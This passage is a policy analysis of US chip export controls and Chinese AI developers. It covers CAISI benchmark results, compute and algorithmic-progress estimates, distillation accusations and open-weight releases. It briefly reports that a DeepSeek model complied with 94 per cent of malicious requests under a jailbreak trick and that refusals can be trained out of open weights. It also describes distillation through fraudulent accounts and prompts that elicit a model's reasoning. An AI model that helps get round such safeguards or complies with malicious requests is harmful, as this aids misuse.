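The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department.

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against four American ones, and published the results in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also cost 35 per cent less to use for similar performance, so DeepSeek's cheap training had not made its models cheaper for users.

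The updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This reflects poorly on DeepSeek's caution, but it matters less to the danger of the published weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and CAISI's report. People had downloaded R1 alone 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by the time Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* appeared.

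CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved on seven of the nine benchmarks, followed by an overall score.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
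|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Overall score (Elo) | All five subjects | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

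On the overall scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro therefore multiplies the odds by about 12. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI placed V4-Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to CAISI. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by three to six months on reasoning.

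CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in DeepSeek looking weak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4-Pro's results, followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. V4-Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks whose tasks CAISI describes as held out, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them, even by accident. This evidence makes an eight-month lag more credible than a two-month one, although the gap varied by subject. V4-Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and science and far behind it in cybersecurity, where CAISI tested it on only a sample of the tasks and estimated its results on the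 rest.

V4-Pro cost users less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

### Did the controls fail, or were they badly drawn?

By the strictest standard, which is keeping a country from developing any model near the frontier, the controls failed. Four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the new reasoning models, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, for free. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that export controls can't completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that developers are adapting to limits on hardware rather than being held back by them, and that export controls alone will largely fail.

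Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than to the most advanced chips. That is only partly true of V3, because the H800s it was trained on calculate as fast as the H100, then the standard chip for frontier training in the United States. The explanation looks weaker still for V4, since Chatham House published its comment more than six months before Unemployment Labs found the Blackwell fingerprints. DeepSeek's models show how much a skilled team can do with a few thousand good chips, but provide little evidence of what it could do with poor ones.

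Defenders of export controls can reply that the 2022 rule was badly designed because it left the H800 legal. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observes that DeepSeek built a large enough cluster while the restrictions were still tightening. If Nvidia's account is right, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on legally acquired chips, so neither model shows that a company can overcome a ban on the chips it needs.

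But a better rule might not have prevented V3 either, because of High-Flyer's A100s. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at full speed. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them would match V3's pretraining compute in:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁶ seconds, or 35 days

In practice, training V3 on A100s might have taken longer. The A100 is older and lacks the fast 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used, High-Flyer may have needed some of the chips for trading, and they may not all have been in one cluster. Even so, DeepSeek could probably have trained V3 without any H800s, because High-Flyer, its backer, had bought enough A100s before the export controls existed, and the controls can't recover chips a company already owns.

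If the 2,048 H800s used for V3 ran at the same speed, they could complete V4-Pro's pretraining in a little over five months. Newer chips would have shortened the run, but DeepSeek did not strictly need them for pretraining of that size.

### Did the controls slow DeepSeek or make it more efficient?

Liang's complaint, the limited capacity at V4's launch and the eight-month lag are evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek, and training compute provides some more. V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and took about three times as much compute to pretrain. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found among frontier models, it would have taken eight or nine times as much. V3 used about a twelfth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and V4-Pro used about a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat because they leave out V4's post-training, in which DeepSeek trained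 separate specialist models and then combined them.

A shortage of chips would explain this pattern, but so would a smaller budget, a younger company or a deliberate preference for small models. Chips were probably scarcer for experiments and for serving users than for the final training run. ChinaTalk reported that Chinese researchers and investors who met privately in January 2025, days after R1's release, concluded that "no company has enough" compute. That conclusion applied to companies in general, including those whose chip purchases were limited only by money.

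According to Rhodium Group, BIS expected the controls' effect to grow, with Chinese developers falling behind as Blackwell chips became standard elsewhere by 2026. V4 would have been a good test of this prediction if DeepSeek had trained it without Blackwell chips, but the company probably had them. The eight-month lag therefore shows how far behind a developer can be under leaky controls, and the lag under tight controls remains unknown.

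Alternatively, scarcity may have made DeepSeek more efficient. Its engineers put a lot of work into V3's communication between chips, where the H800 is weaker than the H100. Liang also told his interviewer that DeepSeek was looking for new designs to get better results from limited resources.

Not all of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the chip controls, though. One of V3's main innovations, a way of reducing the memory a model needs to generate text, began with a young researcher's personal interest, according to the same interview. Mixtures of experts, the source of V3's biggest saving, were in use long before the controls. Companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper training, because they can spend the savings on larger models.

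DeepSeek published its methods along with its models. Rhodium Group expects developers outside China to adopt the methods and build bigger models, which could preserve the American lead. But the methods also reduce the compute that developers everywhere need to reach a given ability. If the chip controls encouraged DeepSeek's methods, the controls also made it harder to limit dangerous weights.

### The missing comparison

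These explanations are compatible. The 2022 rule could have been too weak to prevent V3 but still have delayed DeepSeek's later work and pushed its engineers to use compute more efficiently.

The dates and numbers of the chips are the most useful evidence for distinguishing between the explanations. They show that legal purchases and existing stock mostly explain V3, while V4 is more relevant to whether the government can enforce its rules. CAISI's tests are strong evidence that DeepSeek had not fully caught up by April 2026. Neither the chip data nor the tests can establish how much of the gap the controls caused.

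Measuring how the chip controls affected DeepSeek would require knowing what it would have built with free access to chips. There is no earlier baseline, because DeepSeek released no major models before the controls began. Meta had free access to H100s, and DeepSeek's V3 equalled one of Meta's models with a small fraction of the compute, so chips alone don't determine the outcome. But Meta differs from DeepSeek in too many other ways to serve as a control.

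DeepSeek's internal records would be more useful than any further test of its models for measuring how much the chip controls delayed it. A list of the experiments it postponed for lack of chips, or a log of how long researchers waited for the cluster in 2025, could show whether the delay was weeks or years. Without such records, everything DeepSeek has released is consistent with both an official's belief that the controls delayed it by eight months and a critic's belief that they didn't delay it at all.

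## Cheaper training, copied outputs and Chinese-made chips

Even perfectly enforced chip controls would stop working once developers could reach a dangerous capability with a handful of chips, or with chips made without American technology. The fourth premise is that neither will happen soon. Better training methods, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Huawei's growing chip production all count against this premise.

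### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. If one developer needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain level and another needs 3 × 10²⁵ a year later, progress has been threefold. The term covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and data may account for more of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older and has a fairly similar design.

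Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predicted text, they found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other figures close to theirs, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

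Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so the researchers combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then looked at families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, which showed how much compute alone raises the score. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithmic progress:

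yearly reduction in compute = exp(Δb ÷ k)

Here Δb is the yearly rise in the score with compute held constant, and k is the rise from multiplying compute by about 2.7. With average values of 0.297 and 0.168, the reduction is about sixfold. But the result is very sensitive to k. The estimate is fourfold with the Llama 2 family and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 family, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

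*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest of these estimates. The paper sorts models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on ten benchmarks and tracks the smallest training run that had reached each score. At the median score level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

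### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining and measures only how well models predict text. MIRI's figure includes post-training and measures catch-up, or how cheaply a follower can repeat what another developer has done. Followers can read the leader's papers and train on its models' outputs, but Ho and Denain's group excluded models trained on such outputs.

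Catch-up is the better measure for anyone worried about published weights, because it shows how soon a second or a tenth developer could produce a given model, but it is also the least certain. Across MIRI's score levels, the yearly fall ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that some of the trend lines mean very little. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Taking other evidence into account, the author forecasts a 20-fold fall each year, with a range of 2 to 200.

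Progress may also depend on how much compute a developer already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains at the scale of 2023's largest runs. A developer confined to a small cluster would therefore get much less from the same ideas. But the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, so their evidence comes from far below frontier scale.

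Epoch AI's author guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. A threefold rate is probably too slow for a follower that can copy, and the 60-fold estimate depends heavily on a few steep trend lines.

### When a 10²⁶ FLOP capability costs 10²⁵

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C is:

years = log(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ log r

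The training compute needed for a given capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3) if it drops threefold a year, and in one year if it drops tenfold. The last column of the table gives the time until the capability requires 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a Chinese company could do in 90 days on the B200s it can rent without triggering the November licence requirement.

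| Yearly progress | Months until 10²⁵ FLOP | Months until 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 43 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 26 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 20 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 17 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 11 |

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,600 B200s for 90 days, fewer than Moonshot probably used for Kimi K3. On most of these estimates, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would be within reach of several Chinese developers in one to two years, and a company could train a model with it on legally rented chips about a year later. Progress may slow, especially if the easiest gains have already been made. A government could lower its threshold each year, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for training.

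Limits on chips might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers have to test new methods before they can trust them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some methods take large training runs to develop, while others need little total computation but many chips at once. In the experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, methods that work at any scale cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5, but the most valuable methods needed a lot of compute to be effective. Chip limits would hold other developers back in this way only if those with plenty of chips don't publish their discoveries.

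### Whether the leaders keep their advantage

A common reply is that leading developers use the same advances. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets everyone do more with the compute they have, so the developer with the most compute stays ahead and usually discovers new capabilities, including dangerous ones, first.

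Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, and that the best model's compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Meanwhile, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold.

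The lead may not last on every measure. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually approach the leaders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote, shows that this depends on what people want from a model. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has a maximum, such as the percentage of short programming tasks that a model completes correctly. But the leader can stay ahead forever on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task a model can manage.

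The performance gap between developers can take years to narrow, though. By Fogelson and colleagues' figures, halving a model's error takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose two developers start with equal error rates and better methods make their compute three times as effective each year, but only one also increases its compute fivefold a year. The gap between their error rates would widen for nearly four years, and would take about ten years from the start to shrink to half its peak.

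A lasting lead does little to contain dangerous weights, because a model remains dangerous after better ones overtake it. The lead is more useful in cybersecurity, where Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to use stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker. Premise 4 therefore holds for a year or two after a capability appears, which helps only if someone uses that time to prepare.

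### Copying a stronger model's outputs

A developer can save compute through distillation, which means training its model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's developer has already done the trial and error, so the student can learn from finished answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 per cent of the compute used for the teacher.

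Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training a new one because the developer skips pretraining. A developer can take an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a closed model's answers. Chip controls have little effect on this, since the developer mainly needs accounts with the company that runs the closed model.

American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but they object when competitors distil them without permission. In 2026 they repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing so. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models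 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A later Anthropic report names seven developers and gives much larger numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
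| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used the records to fine-tune three generations of Qwen. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.

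In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US companies' models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At the end of the month, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

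China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington is applying a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

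### How much capability the copying produced

The accusations indicate how much text Chinese developers may have collected, but that amount is a poor measure of how much the text improved their models. The US agencies claim "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. The companies making accusations also compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records.

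The amount of copied text suggests that it supplements ordinary training. The US agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024, while DeepSeek pretrained V3 alone on 14.8 trillion. A small amount of text can still help a great deal in post-training, where a few good examples of reasoning may save a developer many failed attempts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Signs of Blackwell use in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's newest models support that conclusion, since companies that could rely on copying alone would have little reason to seek out thousands of restricted chips.

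A better test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but only the developers could do that. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rougher test. The company says early evidence suggests they have cut the data taken from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, the copying was probably not essential. However, IBTimes UK reports unverified, anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to copying from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

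Distillation can spread dangerous abilities in a way that chip controls can't prevent. Even if a company keeps its weights private, a competitor can use the answers it sells to build a model with similar skills and publish it. Safeguards on the answers seem to help. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Z.ai first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up because the defences were too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

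### Chips made in China

Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 Ascend and other AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure their computing power. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, an assumption used only for illustration, together they could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 50 days. In practice, the chips go to many customers, who often use them to run models rather than train them.

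The main limit on fabrication is the ban on EUV lithography machines. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. The method works, and TSMC and Samsung once used it, but each extra pass can introduce defects. Rhodium Group cites anonymous reports from early 2025 that the share of usable chips on SMIC's Ascend line had risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, which would double output from the same number of wafers.

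Memory may be harder to replace. In early 2025, Rhodium Group described Huawei's Ascend chips as wholly dependent on South Korean high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had barred from export to China the previous December. Newspapers had reported the plan six months before the ban, so Huawei had time to stockpile it. Rhodium expected the stockpile to last for a while but not indefinitely. Once it runs out, the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make will depend largely on whether Chinese companies, above all CXMT, can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

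The best evidence that a developer can train a large model without Nvidia chips is LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large systems of chips designed specifically for AI. The term could describe Huawei's systems or Google's, so it doesn't identify the manufacturer. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the published weights, which supports Meituan's account but doesn't prove it, because a developer can avoid leaving a fingerprint.

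LongCat-2.0 is still an exception, since the newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from nine other Chinese developers all matched Nvidia chips. Chinese chips are an alternative for some training, but most leading developers evidently still preferred Nvidia's when they could get them.

### Controls on foundries and chipmaking tools

A Chinese company that designs AI chips but owns no factory could try to have them made by TSMC. TSMC might not know what a chip is for, and the designer has an incentive to describe it as harmless. The US foundry due-diligence rule therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless its designer is approved or authorised. For other designers, the foundry needs evidence that the chip falls below the limits before treating it as unrestricted.

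BIS tightened this rule in November 2026, alongside its new restrictions on renting chips. According to Morrison Foerster, fabricators and the companies that package and test chips now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip designer or its parent company is based. Packaging matters because it can join several modest chips into one powerful processor.

The foundry rule pushes Chinese designers towards SMIC, where they compete with Huawei for limited capacity. Only controls on tools and materials can limit what SMIC makes. The United States has ordered American toolmakers to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. This servicing helped SMIC keep its machines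 running and improve its methods.

The proposed MATCH Act targets this part of the supply chain, which is why it worries ASML. The US government already claims authority over foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one American chip, although it has exempted some partner countries. A new law would have the most effect if it covered servicing as well as sales, because SMIC already owns many of the machines it needs. Toolmakers argue that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the maintenance, and that foreign companies would no longer see what Chinese factories can do.

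### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's objection that export controls strengthen Huawei is about the controls on chips. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how much Huawei can produce, however many customers it has. If SMIC is already making as many of Huawei's Ascend chips as it can, more demand will at first raise prices and lengthen waits rather than increase output.

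Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, which is consistent with the claim that the controls help the company, but worldwide demand for AI chips was also rising fast. Rhodium Group observed in early 2025 that US policy had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls. Whether the controls are worthwhile despite this drawback depends on how long China takes to catch up. Chatham House points to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which appeared in 2023 despite American controls, as a sign that such restrictions do not stay effective for long.

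For now, the controls probably both strengthen Huawei's position at home and limit how many chips it can make. The greater danger for the control of model weights comes later, if developers can train just as well on Huawei chips made with Chinese tools and memory. Only the Chinese government could then set conditions on what those developers do with the weights.

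## Whether fewer capable producers means fewer released weights

Part of the fifth premise is that developers that keep their chips will withhold dangerous weights. So far, most developers with unrestricted access to chips have kept their best models private and published weaker ones. However, France's Mistral has published its largest model, and one publisher is enough to put a capability online.

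### Who publishes the strongest weights

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot had the highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

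A French ranking based on tests by Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, described in HeadTopics' *Classement IA*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models at the end of November, with 93.2 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 91.3, followed by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro and the older Kimi K3. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 19th overall, and Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon scored between 101.5 and 105.4. Moonshot's own more favorable tests, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

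Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index and estimates the training compute of some of them. The table shows selected open-weight models from its May 2026 data.

| Model | Developer | Country | Released | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | April 2026 | 151.6 | None given |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | China | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
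| GLM-5 | Z.ai | China | February 2026 | 146.6 | None given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | China | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | United States | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

OpenAI used about as much compute for gpt-oss-120b as Alibaba did for its Qwen model, although OpenAI had far more chips. OpenAI could have trained a stronger open-weight model but evidently preferred not to.

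### What developers with plenty of chips release

American developers publish many models, including gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Nvidia has a commercial reason to publish, since people who download a model need chips to run it. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* listed IBM, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI as other American publishers in 2025, but rated none of the American or French models as highly as the top Chinese ones.

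Mistral has come closer to publishing at the frontier. It released Mistral Large 4 as a preview on 6 October 2026 and posted the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Mistral says it scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, though below the leading Chinese models. The company acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier. It says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests, but this offers little protection once the weights are public.

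A developer's access to chips only weakly determines whether it releases its models' weights. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and then released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August. It had plenty of chips throughout, so its changes of policy must have had other causes.

The largest American developers do keep the weights of their flagship models private. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that month, all closed. The companies may do this more for business reasons than out of caution, because a company that charges for access has little reason to give the weights away. Some limits on access are clearly about safety, though. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, a version of its best model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI offers GPT-6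 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Chinese developers have shown some caution too. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners tested it in the meantime. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The company says this lowered the model's score on one exploit-writing test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Both companies still published the weights.

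The earlier example assumes that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of withholding a model, which makes a small group of producers look safer than it may be. If one member always publishes, the chance that everyone withholds is zero, however small the group. Removing Chinese developers would therefore make the best published model less capable without ending open release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much lower. Raschka measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If Ergo were the best remaining model, losing the Chinese models would set open weights back by about 12 weeks. The setback could grow, because Western developers would also lose the methods their Chinese competitors publish.

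### How far behind open models are

A lag in months is the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 analysis. The average gap in score was 8 points, roughly what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The gap may therefore be wider than the four-month lag suggests.

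Public benchmarks could also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models* found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't train on. Part of the difference may come from the testing, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that may serve open models badly.

The most careful work on a dangerous ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and also had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

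On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The overall lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

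AISI warns against applying these figures beyond cyber. A model that is four months behind at hacking can be level at giving advice on biology, or much further behind. AISI also cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Later tests point to a similar or slightly longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October, was six to seven months behind. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

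### Whether scarce chips encourage open release

Some observers think that chip controls cause open releases. A developer with few chips can't serve many users. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies and customers can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer gains users and influence without buying more chips. If this is right, tightening the controls could reduce the number of capable developers while making the remaining ones more likely to publish their weights.

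Moonshot's licence shows how a developer can earn money this way. Anyone may use and modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot to offer it to others as a service. Large products built on it must display the Kimi name. Alibaba's behaviour also fits the claim. It runs its own cloud service, so it has more capacity to serve customers than a start-up. It publishes smaller Qwen models but keeps its largest, Qwen3-Max and Qwen4-Max, closed.

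But Alibaba faces the same American export rules as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so scarcity doesn't always lead to open release. Mistral can buy all the chips it can afford, yet it also publishes its weights and charges companies that want to sell access to them. Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below Kimi K3 and added a faster version, which suggests it can serve more customers.

The developers' own explanations give the claim little support. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, value open weights for spreading power more widely. With its November release, Moonshot promised to keep advancing "open intelligence". DeepSeek has complained about a shortage of computing power, but to explain V4's price, not its decision to publish the weights. These statements don't settle the matter, because companies might rather give a principled reason than admit weakness.

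A simpler explanation is that a little-known challenger gains more from releasing its weights for free than it loses in sales, whether or not it is short of chips. A chip shortage probably strengthens that incentive for small Chinese developers. If Moonshot or DeepSeek began to keep their best models closed after getting a large new supply of chips, the scarcity explanation would look much stronger.

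### What a delay is worth

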